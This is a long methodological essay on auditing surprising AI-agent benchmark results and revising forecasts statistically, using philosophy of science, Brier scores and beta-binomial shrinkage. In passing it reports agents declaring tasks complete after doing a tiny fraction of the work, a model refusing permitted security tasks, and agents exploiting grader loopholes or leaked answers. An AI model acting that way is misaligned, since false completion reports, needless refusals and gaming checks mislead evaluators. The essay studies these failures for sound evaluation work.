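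A larger budget does not always improve results. AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and suggests that agents gain most where they can check their own work, as in programming. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a study of several security and fraud benchmarks, found a negligible gain for one model on *Cybench*, but *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success there rises unevenly with spending. The two studies tested different models, which may explain the disagreement, since AISI's results suggest that newer models make better use of extra tokens. Models can also differ on the same tasks. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's varied by at most 3.7 points.

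Some agents fail with most of their token budget unused. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to build efficient tools for large workloads within 5 million tokens. One agent overlooked a warning that it had seen only part of the input file, answered 49 cases out of millions, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. When the researchers stopped enforcing the limit, some agents improved substantially and others did not.

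A larger budget can also make a scaffold look better than it is. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared web agents that build up a memory or a library of skills with a plain agent. Given a similar budget for extra steps, the plain agent had the best average success rate on the benchmark WebArena with each of the three models tested. A forecaster surprised by a new scaffold's result should therefore check how large a budget it used before raising forecasts for other tasks.

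The cleanest way to compare budgets, as *Beyond Success Rate* explains, is to check whether a completed run would have succeeded under a lower limit. For MOTP, the evaluator looks up how many tokens the agent had used when it submitted the flag. This method assumes the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit. An agent that knows it has only 2 million tokens may hurry, so a few fresh attempts with that limit give better evidence. The evaluator should also check the actual token count, because some systems check the limit only between steps. *GateTruth* points out that a single long step can then take an agent over the limit.

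A forecast for a dangerous task can be right about the stated token budget and still mislead a safety team, because an attacker could use a larger one. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, which an attacker could easily afford. Forecasters can account for this by giving separate probabilities for different budgets, such as 2, 10 and 50 million tokens. After the run, evaluators can report success as a curve over the same range, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, a failure there may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

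### Correct work recorded as failure

Faulty tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, but the tests imported a new function by a name that wasn't in the description, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

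SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post about an independent audit of the whole benchmark, describes 15% to 24% of the cases as unsolvable because their descriptions are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

A forecaster who predicts failure on such a task will be right, but perhaps for the wrong reason. If someone later repairs the tests and the agent passes, the result looks like an unexpected success, although the agent may have been solving the task all along. The evaluator can check for this fault by giving the grader several correct answers written in different ways, all of which should pass.

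An agent can also fail a task it is able to do because it never seriously tried. In 2025, AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models on security tasks. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by submitting an apology instead of a flag. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve those tasks. A different prompt or a little extra training might remove the refusals, and a forecaster who had assumed the model was incapable would then be surprised.

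### Why expected results need the same checks

Most people would audit only G and I, the two unexpected successes among the ten results in the invented example. Suppose the audit finds that the agent got its answer to I from a leak, and the evaluator changes the result from 1 to 0. The total falls from 7 to 6, closer to the forecast of 5.5, and the average Brier score improves from 0.2055 to 0.1255.

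Suppose the agent had also found a leaked answer to B, which had a 90% forecast. Nobody would check, because the agent was expected to solve B, but if someone did, the average Brier score would go back to 0.2055. An evaluator who checks only surprising results removes errors that hurt the forecaster's score and keeps those that help it, so the record moves towards the forecast whether or not the forecast was good.

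Expected successes can include more false results than unexpected ones, even when their error rate is much lower. For example, an agent might have 30 unexpected and 270 expected successes on a benchmark. Reviewers check all 30 unexpected successes and find six false. They check a random 45 of the expected ones and find two false, which implies about 12 in the full 270. That is about twice as many as among the unexpected successes, so a correction to the overall score has to include both groups.

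An evaluator with limited time can therefore check every surprise in either direction, plus random samples of the expected successes and expected failures, and extrapolate from the samples. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend that people check the labels a language model assigns to transcripts by validating a balanced sample from every class. Small samples leave a lot of room for error, so even if reviewers find no false successes among 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Reviewers should know neither the forecasts nor whether the grader accepted the work.

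The same group's study of *τ-bench* shows how scores can rise when reviewers look mainly for errors that make agents fail. They checked the benchmark's airline section, starting with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks where better agents did relatively worse. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, and excluding these raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

But removing half the tasks nearly doubles the average whenever agents almost never solve that half. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the excluded tasks was about 1.6%. The reviewers found real errors, so the original score did understate what the agents could do. The doubling doesn't show, though, that the agents would have solved repaired versions of the excluded tasks. A search that starts from failures will also seldom find a grader that is too lenient. OpenAI's 59.4% has the same limitation, because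 the company chose those 138 problems based on failures.

The table lists the main explanations for a surprising result and how to recognise each one. More than one may apply to the same task.

| Cause | Sign in the data | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Fresh attempts succeed about as often as forecast | Neither |
| The agent is more capable than expected | Fresh attempts succeed far more often than forecast, by the intended route and within the stated set-up and budget | Forecast |
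| The task has an easier legitimate route | The transcript shows a valid shortcut that the forecaster's reasons did not mention | Forecast |
| The grader is too lenient | It accepts a known wrong answer | Benchmark |
| The agent exploited a loophole or found a leaked answer | The transcript shows it, and success becomes rarer once the evaluator closes the gap | Benchmark |
| The model memorised the answer | It recites the solution from the task's name, or fails when the task is altered | Benchmark |
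| The set-up differed from the record | Success disappears in the set-up that the forecaster described | Neither |
| The budget was larger than stated | The agent succeeded only after passing the stated limit | Neither |
| The tests reject correct work (a false failure) | The grader fails a valid solution written in a different way | Benchmark |
| The agent refused (a false sign of inability) | The transcript contains little or no work on the task | Forecast of the result, though perhaps not of the ability |

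## What an unexpected success refutes

Suppose the checks find nothing wrong with the success on task I. The agent found the flag for MOTP by noticing the faulty password comparison, it stayed within its budget, and the grader was right to accept the answer. The forecaster had predicted failure. Whether that prediction was mistaken depends on what it claimed, because people who say that an agent will fail may mean any of four things:

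- "It can't do this" puts the success probability at zero in the recorded set-up. One confirmed success refutes the claim outright.
- "It probably won't do this" is what a 10% forecast means. The claim survives, since a forecaster who gives ten tasks a 10% chance each should expect about one success.
- "It is worse at web tasks than at cryptography" compares two pass rates. If the agent had solved 3 of 10 web tasks and 7 of 10 cryptography tasks, one more web success would hardly affect the comparison.
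- "It will fail because it won't notice the faulty comparison" gives a reason. The transcript refutes that reason if the agent noticed the comparison. If the agent had found an easier route, the forecaster would have been wrong about the task, and nobody would yet know whether the agent can spot such a fault.

### When a probability counts as refuted

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and he saw that claims about probability are a problem for this view. In his example, someone claims that a coin lands heads half the time, and it then lands heads on every toss. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, says that we would drop the claim in practice, but that the tosses do not logically contradict it, because a fair coin has some chance of producing any finite run of heads. Many such runs don't contradict it either, because together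 they are just one longer improbable run.

A forecaster could defend the 10% forecast for task I in the same way forever. If the agent solved the task in ten out of ten fresh attempts, the forecaster could reply that this happens once in ten billion times. Popper thought that anyone who allows such replies can explain anything, and could even call gravity a long coincidence among particles that move at random.

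He therefore proposed a rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. Improbable things may still happen under this rule, but if people can make one happen again and again, they should treat its supposed low probability as refuted. An agent would therefore have to solve task I repeatedly, not just once, to refute the 10% probability.

The repetitions have to use the set-up that the forecast describes. Karl Popper regarded probabilities as objective properties of an experimental set-up, according to his entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Likewise, the 10% probability is a property of the model, scaffold, budget and task together.

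The rule leaves open how improbable a result must be before we reject the forecast. Popper answered that with enough repetitions the exact cut-off hardly matters. Suppose one evaluator rejects the 10% forecast when a result at least as extreme had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance, and another requires less than one in a million. With ten attempts, the first evaluator needs six successes and the second needs eight. With a thousand attempts, the pass rates they need are close, at about 13% and 15%. Few people can afford a thousand attempts at one task, so an evaluator should write the cut-off into the pre-run record.

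### The assumptions behind a prediction

A reproducible success shows that something was wrong with the forecast, but not what. The forecaster's 10% rested on several beliefs, including that the agent rarely notices faults of this kind, that MOTP has no easier solution, and that the scaffold shows the agent the whole file. Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists are always in this position. They derive a prediction from a group of hypotheses, and when it fails, they learn only that at least one of the hypotheses is false.

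Duhem's best-known example is Newton's theory that light consists of particles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the physicist Foucault found the opposite. Many people took this to refute the particle theory. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted the combination of the particle hypothesis and Newton's other assumptions, such as those about how matter attracts and repels the particles, so a determined defender could have kept the particles and changed the other assumptions.

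Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the cause of an illness from its symptoms, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it. An evaluator can test some parts separately, as a watchmaker does, by giving the grader a known wrong answer without running an agent, or by cutting off network access while changing nothing else.

Repeated runs of one task can't separate the agent's ability from the task's difficulty. In the Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on the difference between the two, so an agent that solves MOTP 60% of the time may be stronger than the forecaster thought, or MOTP may be easier. The evaluator can tell which by running other agents on MOTP and this agent on other tasks. If weaker agents also solve MOTP more often than expected, the forecaster probably misjudged the task's difficulty.

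### How hard the test was

Some results agree with a forecast without giving it much support. The agent failed on task J, as the 5% forecast suggested it would, but it would also have failed half the time if its real chance of success had been 50%. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this point. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that data can support a claim only if they agree with it and there was a high probability that the claim would have done worse if it were false. She calls that probability the severity of the test.

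Severity is easy to calculate for a run of failures. If an evaluator claims that the agent's success probability is below some level, the claim's severity is the chance that an agent exactly at that level would have succeeded at least once in the same number of attempts.

| Failures in a row | Severity for "below 30%" | Severity for "below 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% |
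| 59 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Ten failures are therefore good evidence that an agent would be unreliable at a job, but they are poor evidence that it is harmless. An evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a 5% chance of success per attack with the usual 95% confidence.

A success on MOTP is a more severe test, because an agent that couldn't break into the server would almost never submit the right flag. The test loses this severity if the grader is lenient or the answer has leaked, so the audit has to come first.

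Mayo also warns that the way people select a result can weaken the evidence it provides. If the forecasts for G to J were exactly right, the agent would still solve at least one of the four tasks 52% of the time. An evaluator who searched the results for a surprise success would then wrongly reject the forecasts each time one occurred. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, each correctly forecast at 5%, this would happen 92% of the time.

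One criticism of severity, made in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, is that a test that requires the same severity at every sample size does not converge, however much data it receives. The required severity has to rise towards 100% as the sample grows. For an evaluator with a few dozen attempts, selection is a bigger concern than this problem.

### Two successes among four predicted failures

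A fairer test includes all four predicted failures, whatever happened on them. Their forecasts were 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.65 expected successes, and the agent solved two. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no success is

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.479.

The chance of exactly one success is the sum of four products, one for each task that could be the exception:

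0.205 + 0.120 + 0.053 + 0.025 = 0.403.

That leaves 1 − 0.479 − 0.403 = 0.118 for two or more. A forecaster with perfect probabilities would see a result like this about one time in eight, so an evaluator using a 5% cut-off would not reject the forecasts. The forecasts look somewhat too low, but four tasks are too few to say more.

The calculation treats the two surprises as independent, but they may share a cause. Suppose the forecaster underestimated the agent's general ability, so that the true log-odds of success are 1 higher on every task. The four probabilities become 54%, 40%, 23% and 13%, and the chance of two or more successes rises from 12% to 39%. The actual results on G to J, two solved and two failed, are 2.9 times as likely under this hypothesis as under the original forecasts.

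A stronger agent should also have done better on the other six tasks, but the results on those tasks are slight evidence against the agent being stronger. It failed on E, where a stronger agent would have had an 86% chance of success instead of 70%. Over all ten tasks, the results favour the stronger agent by only 2.3 to 1. An evaluator who studied only the predicted failures would have overlooked this.

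Before the run, a careful forecaster may have suspected that the forecasts might share an error, without knowing its direction. For example, they might have thought the agent equally likely to be strong, with chances of 50%, 35%, 18% and 9% on the four tasks, or weak, with chances of 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The average for each task is still the original forecast, but successes now tend to occur together, and the chance of two or more is 16%. Two surprises are therefore less remarkable if the forecaster doubted that the tasks were independent, even though the written forecasts are the same.

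### Comparing two hypotheses about task I

Suppose two colleagues had disagreed about task I before the run. One gave the agent a 2% chance and the other 50%. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result was under each hypothesis:

0.50 / 0.02 = 25.

When one forecaster says an event almost never happens, a single occurrence is much stronger evidence than a single non-occurrence. The agent's success favours the second colleague by 25 to 1 (0.50/0.02). If the agent had failed, the ratio would have favoured the first by only about 2 to 1 (0.98/0.50). It would take five failures to outweigh the one success.

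The ratio is not strong evidence for 50%, because it compares 50% with only one rival. Mayo uses the term "fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism" for declaring a hypothesis well supported because it beat one rival when others were available. In an example she takes from her opponents, a white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it overwhelmingly supports the claim that 90% are white compared with that claim, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90% rather than 30%.

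On task I, the neglected rivals include the forecaster's own 10% and the hypothesis that the agent always succeeds. A success is only 5 times as likely at 50% as at 10%, and it is twice as likely if the agent always succeeds as it is at 50%. Mayo cites the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis on which things had to turn out exactly as they did. The success is strong evidence against 2%, but it leaves open a wide range of higher values, all of which a new estimate for task I has to weigh.

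The ratio is 25 whether the colleagues chose task I in advance or picked it because the agent had solved it. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whom Mayo criticises, accept this because they think only the probability of the observed data under the competing hypotheses matters. Mayo replies that a method that ignores selection will often give strong evidence for effects that don't exist. In benchmark forecasting, the colleagues can largely avoid this dispute by each writing down a probability for every task before the run. The evaluator can then multiply the ratios for all the tasks, so nobody can select only the favourable ones.

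### Judging forecasters by their surprises

When people examine forecasts only after something extreme has happened, a forecaster who always predicts disaster will look best, and an honest one has to choose between accuracy and reputation. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with two cases. The press credited economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis with exceptional skill. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists later won on appeal.

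They showed this by simulating 10,000 cases. One forecaster used all the available information correctly. An "extremist" made the same forecasts but added 2.5 to each, or two and a half times the typical spread of the outcomes. Over all the cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the smaller error, 1.61 against 2.12.

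The running example can mislead in the same way. We can see this by comparing the original forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, with that of a forecaster who gives every task a 90% chance of success.

| Tasks included | Original forecaster | Always 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The two unexpected successes, G and I | 0.650 | 0.010 |
| All four predicted failures, G to J | 0.336 | 0.410 |
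| All ten tasks | 0.206 | 0.250 |

A forecaster who gives every task a 90% chance of success knows nothing about how the tasks differ. If an evaluator looks only at unexpected successes, this forecaster will seem to understand agents far better than one who predicted that some tasks would fail, but will score worse once the evaluator includes the failures that were correctly predicted.

The selection in the second row is legitimate because it depends on the forecast, which was made before the run. Lerch and colleagues explain that a good forecast stays unbiased when evaluators sort cases by what the forecaster said, but can look biased when they sort by what happened. Someone especially interested in dangerous tasks can therefore choose those tasks in advance, or give them extra weight in the score, without rewarding exaggerated forecasts.

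*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that reporting every case doesn't solve the problem if the report still separates the cases by outcome. In the example, the forecasts average 65% for the seven solved tasks and 32% for the three failed ones. A reader could easily mistake these averages for evidence that the forecaster was too pessimistic about the first group and too optimistic about the second, but even if all ten probabilities had been exactly right, the averages would have been around 76% and 30%. No forecaster can give 100% to all the successes and 0% to all the failures without knowing the results.

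### Excuses and corrections

Forecasters are biased judges of their own misses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics, and asked them to explain the results. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he lists seven defences that experts used when their predictions failed. Experts whose predictions had failed found these defences more persuasive than did those whose predictions had come true. The table applies the defences to task I.

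| Defence | What the forecaster might say | What would make it a fair correction |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast did not hold | "I assumed a smaller budget" | The record states the smaller budget, and the agent usually fails with it |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | "The developers added a new tool that week" | The successes stop when the evaluator removes the tool |
| It nearly went the other way | "The agent found the flag in its very last round" | Most fresh attempts fail |
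| Only the timing was wrong | "I just didn't expect it this year" | The original forecast covered a later date as well, and that part is still open |
| The subject is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast these agents" | The forecaster also stops claiming credit for correct forecasts |
| It was the right mistake to make | "A false alarm would have been worse" | This may justify a decision, but never a probability that the forecaster did not believe |
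| The improbable simply happened | "I said 10%, not zero" | Fresh attempts succeed about 10% of the time |

Each of these defences is sometimes true, so an evaluator can't dismiss them without checking. The last is what a well-calibrated forecaster should say after one success in ten such tasks. Logic doesn't settle the matter either. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge and held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

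Two episodes from astronomy show the difference between a correction and an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit. Adams and Leverrier calculated where it should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. It did not exist, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit.

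Nobody could have told from the form of the two proposals which would succeed. Both were respectable because each specified where to look. A forecaster who credits the new tool for the success on task I has likewise made a second prediction, that the agent will fail without the tool, and should record it before the next run. The evaluator should treat the explanation as an excuse if the forecaster will not name any result that would count against it.

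The same standard must apply to expected and unexpected results, as in the audit. If the new tool makes task I an unfair test, then task D, which the agent solved as predicted, is also unfair.

### Why failures prove less than successes

A single successful attempt establishes that an agent can solve MOTP, but no number of failures can establish that it can't, because that is a claim about every possible attempt. Failures show only that nobody saw the ability under the conditions of the test. For example, AISI's agents solved some security tasks only with a larger token budget.

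Popper noticed that a claim of existence becomes refutable once it has a limit. In his example, no finite series of coin tosses can refute the claim that a zero will eventually follow a one, but two consecutive ones refute the claim that a zero follows every one immediately. An evaluator can set a limit in the same way. The claim "the agent can do this with the right scaffold" is compatible with any result, whereas a week of testing could refute "the agent will solve this at least once in 20 attempts with 2 million tokens".

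A good objection to relying so heavily on a single success is that people who say an agent can do something usually mean it can do it when asked, and a fluke doesn't show this. Popper's own treatment of rare events gives the objection some support. He accepted that the molecules of a gas might, by chance, briefly gather in one part of their container. But Popper refused to call this a physical effect, because a physicist who saw it could not repeat it and so could never rule out an error of observation.

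The objection holds for claims of reliability. An agent that solves MOTP once in fifty attempts is useless to a company that needs the flag today, and we can't tell from one success whether an agent is like that or succeeds every time. The audit removes part of Popper's worry, because another reviewer can follow each step in the transcript.

The usefulness of a rare success also depends on how easily someone can try again and recognise the attempt that worked. With a 2% chance per attempt, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, and on MOTP an attacker will recognise it because it gets them into the server. For a task such as designing a new experiment, where an expert has to read every result to find the good one, a 2% success rate may be of very little use.

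## Revising per-task estimates from pass rates

An evaluator can update the estimate for task I by combining the 10% forecast with the agent's results, weighting each by how much evidence it contains.

### Counting a forecast as attempts

A simple method treats the forecast as a record of earlier attempts. If a 10% forecast counts as five attempts, the evaluator starts with half a success and four and a half failures, then adds the real results. After one success in one attempt, the record is 1.5 successes in 6 attempts, so the revised estimate is 25%.

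For a forecast p worth n0 attempts, followed by s successes and f failures,

revised estimate = (p·n0 + s) / (n0 + s + f).

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The evaluator describes the unknown success probability x by a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to x^(α − 1) (1 − x)^(β − 1). Its mean is α/(α + β), so α = p·n0 and β = (1 − p)·n0 give a mean of p. If the success probability is x, a particular sequence of s successes and f failures has probability x^s (1 − x)^f. Multiplying the two gives

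x^(α + s − 1) (1 − x)^(β + f − 1),

which is another beta distribution, with the successes added to α and the failures to β. Its mean is the revised estimate. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial update.

The table applies it to task I, assuming that the agent passes seven of ten attempts, counting the original success.

| Forecast of 10% is worth | After one success | After seven passes in ten |
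|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 attempts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 attempts | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The choice of n0 matters less as results accumulate. After 70 passes in 100 attempts, the estimate would be 0.69 with n0 = 2 and 0.60 with n0 = 20.

The evaluator should give old results less weight when the agent changes. With n0 = 5, the record after ten attempts is 7.5 successes and 7.5 failures. For a new version of the model, the evaluator might keep the 50% estimate but count it as only five attempts, with 2.5 successes and 2.5 failures. If the new version then fails three times, the estimate falls to 31%, compared with 42% with the old record at full weight.

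### How many attempts a forecast is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 tasks a 10% chance each, and the agent solves ten of them on its first attempt. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated whether the agent has a 10% chance on every task or always solves ten tasks and never solves the other ninety. In the first case, n0, the weight given to the original forecast, should be very large, because even a surprising result on one task should barely change the estimate for that task. In the second, n0 should be close to zero, because one attempt shows whether the agent can solve the task.

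One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, but a second can. Let r be the share of first-attempt successes that the agent repeats on its second attempt. Then

n0 = (1 − r) / (r − p).

If the agent repeats 25% of its successes on tasks with a 10% forecast, n0 is 0.75/0.15, or 5. With more attempts per task, the evaluator can instead average the squared difference between each task's forecast and pass rate, then subtract the part due to chance. If the result is D, then n0 = (average of p(1 − p))/D − 1. For forecasts of 10%, a D of 0.015 again gives n0 = 5. The evaluator should first correct any general bias in the forecasts, because bias increases D and makes n0 too low.

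Agent results suggest that n0 can be very small when the forecast for every task is just the average pass rate. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and sometimes solved the other 35. The variance between runs of the same task was only 34% of what would be expected if every task had the same 19.5% chance of success. If the tasks' chances of success follow a beta distribution, this share equals n0/(n0 + 1), so n0 is about 0.5. A forecast of 19.5% for every task therefore deserves only about as much weight as half an attempt.

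A beta distribution with that mean and n0 predicts 84 tasks that the agent never solves, 10 that it always solves and 34 that it sometimes solves, which almost exactly matches the real counts. A single success on a task raises the estimate from 20% to 73%, and a single failure lowers it from 20% to 7%.

A forecaster who can tell easy tasks from hard ones should get a larger n0, because tasks given the same forecast will have more similar pass rates. The results on task I are also evidence about n0. With a forecast of 10%, seven passes in ten attempts would be about 29 times as likely if n0 were 2 as if it were 20. An evaluator who chose 20 should therefore question that choice before accepting the revised estimate of 30%, although one task is too little evidence to set n0 for all the others.

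### When every attempt fails

If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, its pass rate is zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero too. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not prove success is impossible.

A better method is to find the highest success probability that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

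When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Some programs report 31% after ten failures, because they calculate a two-sided interval and allow only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

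Including a forecast can lower the bound a lot. If an agent has failed task I ten times and the 10% forecast is worth five attempts, the revised estimate is 3.3%, with a 95% chance that the true value is below 13%. Without the forecast, the bound is 26%, so someone who distrusts the forecaster should use that instead.

The usual error bars also fail when an agent nearly always succeeds. For nine passes in ten, they run from 71% to an impossible 109%. A beta distribution that starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives 59% to 98%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a non-Bayesian toolkit but says Bayesian methods are appealing for small samples. It adds that people already tend to misread ordinary confidence intervals as Bayesian ones.

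### Letting tasks inform each other

An agent's results on other tasks can make the estimate for a single task much more precise. When the agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* failed a task in all eight attempts, those attempts alone gave an upper bound of 31% on its success rate. But on most other tasks the agent succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time, and the fitted beta distribution puts its chance of success after eight failures at about 1%.

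A hierarchical model does this systematically, and it can also take account of the agent and the kind of task. One version works as follows:

1. Convert each task's forecast to log-odds.
2. Add a shift for the agent, which is the same on every task.
3. Add a shift for the kind of task, such as web or cryptography.
4. Add a further shift for the task itself.
5. Assume that the shifts of each type are centred on zero, and estimate from the results how widely they vary.
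6. Fit all the shifts together, favouring those that explain the results without being unusually large.

The model pulls the estimates for web tasks close together if the tasks vary little, and gives more weight to each task's own results if they vary a lot. Suppose the agent's results on other web tasks suggest a 60% chance of success on a new one, and this estimate carries as much weight as four attempts. If the agent fails its only attempt at the new task, the estimate drops to 48%. If it fails all twenty attempts, the estimate drops to 10%. Moving a noisy estimate towards the average for similar tasks is called shrinkage.

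The UK AI Security Institute has developed a framework for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses it to analyse four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 general-assistant tasks. Each language model attempted each task ten times at each level of reasoning effort, and most tasks had pass rates of 0 or 1. A statistical model that drew each task's success probability from a beta distribution predicted the results better than one without this extra variation. The beta distribution has parameters p·φ and (1 − p)·φ, so φ plays the same role as n0.

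Luettgau and colleagues argue that these models remain stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where conventional methods become unreliable. They acknowledge the common objection that the starting assumptions are subjective, but reply that stating them openly at least lets people inspect and criticise them.

Their comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on coding and reasoning questions shows why that inspection matters. They started by assuming that the two fields would differ by roughly 0.1 in log-odds, or two to three percentage points near 50%. The model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of about 1.8 in log-odds. The 8,025 answers easily outweighed the assumption, but with only ten answers in each field, it would have pulled the two estimates almost together and hidden a real difference.

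The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software fits these models to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. Its documentation advises people to explore and understand their data before using the software.

### When the agent is better on every task

If an agent does better than forecast on many tasks, the evaluator should also raise the estimates for tasks it has not yet attempted or has failed. The stronger agent considered earlier, with log-odds 1 higher than forecast on every task, would have a 0.40 chance on task H instead of 0.20, and 0.13 on task J instead of 0.05. H rises by more percentage points than J because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%.

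On their own, the ten results in the invented example fit best with a shift of about 1.2. But if the forecaster's past errors about new agents have had a standard deviation of 1, the most probable shift is only about 0.65, which gives estimates of 0.32 for H and 0.09 for J. A full hierarchical model would also lower both estimates somewhat because the agent failed those tasks, without counting any result twice.

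Improvements don't always affect every task in this way. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training, using the business workflows from Li and colleagues' benchmark. The average pass rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points across the five types of business, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. A uniform shift of 1 in log-odds would have raised a 1% pass rate to 2.7%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts from 18% to 42%. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, so an evaluator who applied the average improvement to every task would have overestimated pass rates on the hardest ones.

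The observed pass rate changed between the old and new models on 417 of the 507 tasks, falling on 126. The change was large enough for an approximate 95% interval to exclude zero on only 164 tasks. Shrinkage would reduce many of the other changes to almost nothing, so an evaluator should hesitate to call those tasks easier or harder for the new model.

### Tasks chosen for a surprising pass

People usually run extra attempts on a task because earlier results were unexpected, and those results are likely to overstate the agent's ability. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and attempts each one ten times. There is a 72% chance that it will pass at least one task four or more times. Someone who reports only that task will estimate the agent's chance of passing it at 40% or more.

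Shrinkage corrects for this if the forecasts are calibrated and n0, the number of attempts each forecast is worth, is right. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 500 tasks a 10% chance of being solved, and n0 is five. The agent should solve about 50 tasks on its first attempt. Those 50 have a pass rate of 100% but a revised estimate of 25%, and the agent should solve about 12 or 13 of them on a second attempt.

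The evaluator left out the original success when checking whether luck could explain the result on task I. The revised estimate can include it because the forecast was fixed before the run and already allows for most such tasks being hard. An evaluator who doubts the forecast or the value of n0 can use only the nine fresh attempts. With six passes in those nine and n0 = 5, the estimate is 46%, close to the 50% obtained with all ten attempts.

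Shrinkage can't remove the bias that comes from auditing only surprising results, because the calculation assumes that the recorded results are correct.

### More attempts or more tasks

An evaluator who can run 400 attempts could make 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, or one attempt at each of 400 tasks. The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

To estimate how well an agent will do on new tasks of the same kind, more tasks are better. With M tasks and N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average pass rate as

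(variance of the success probabilities between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M.

Extra attempts reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both. The table applies the formula to an agent whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 2 | 2.9 points |
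| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the evaluator cares about. If the tasks aren't representative, neither more attempts nor more tasks chosen the same way will fix this.

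Repeated attempts help compare two agents on a fixed benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With typical variation between runs, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

A single task can require even more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents tried to improve a program that predicts late flights. The programs were scored by their AUROC on flights the agents had never seen, and each of six pairings of agent and model was run 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared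 on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

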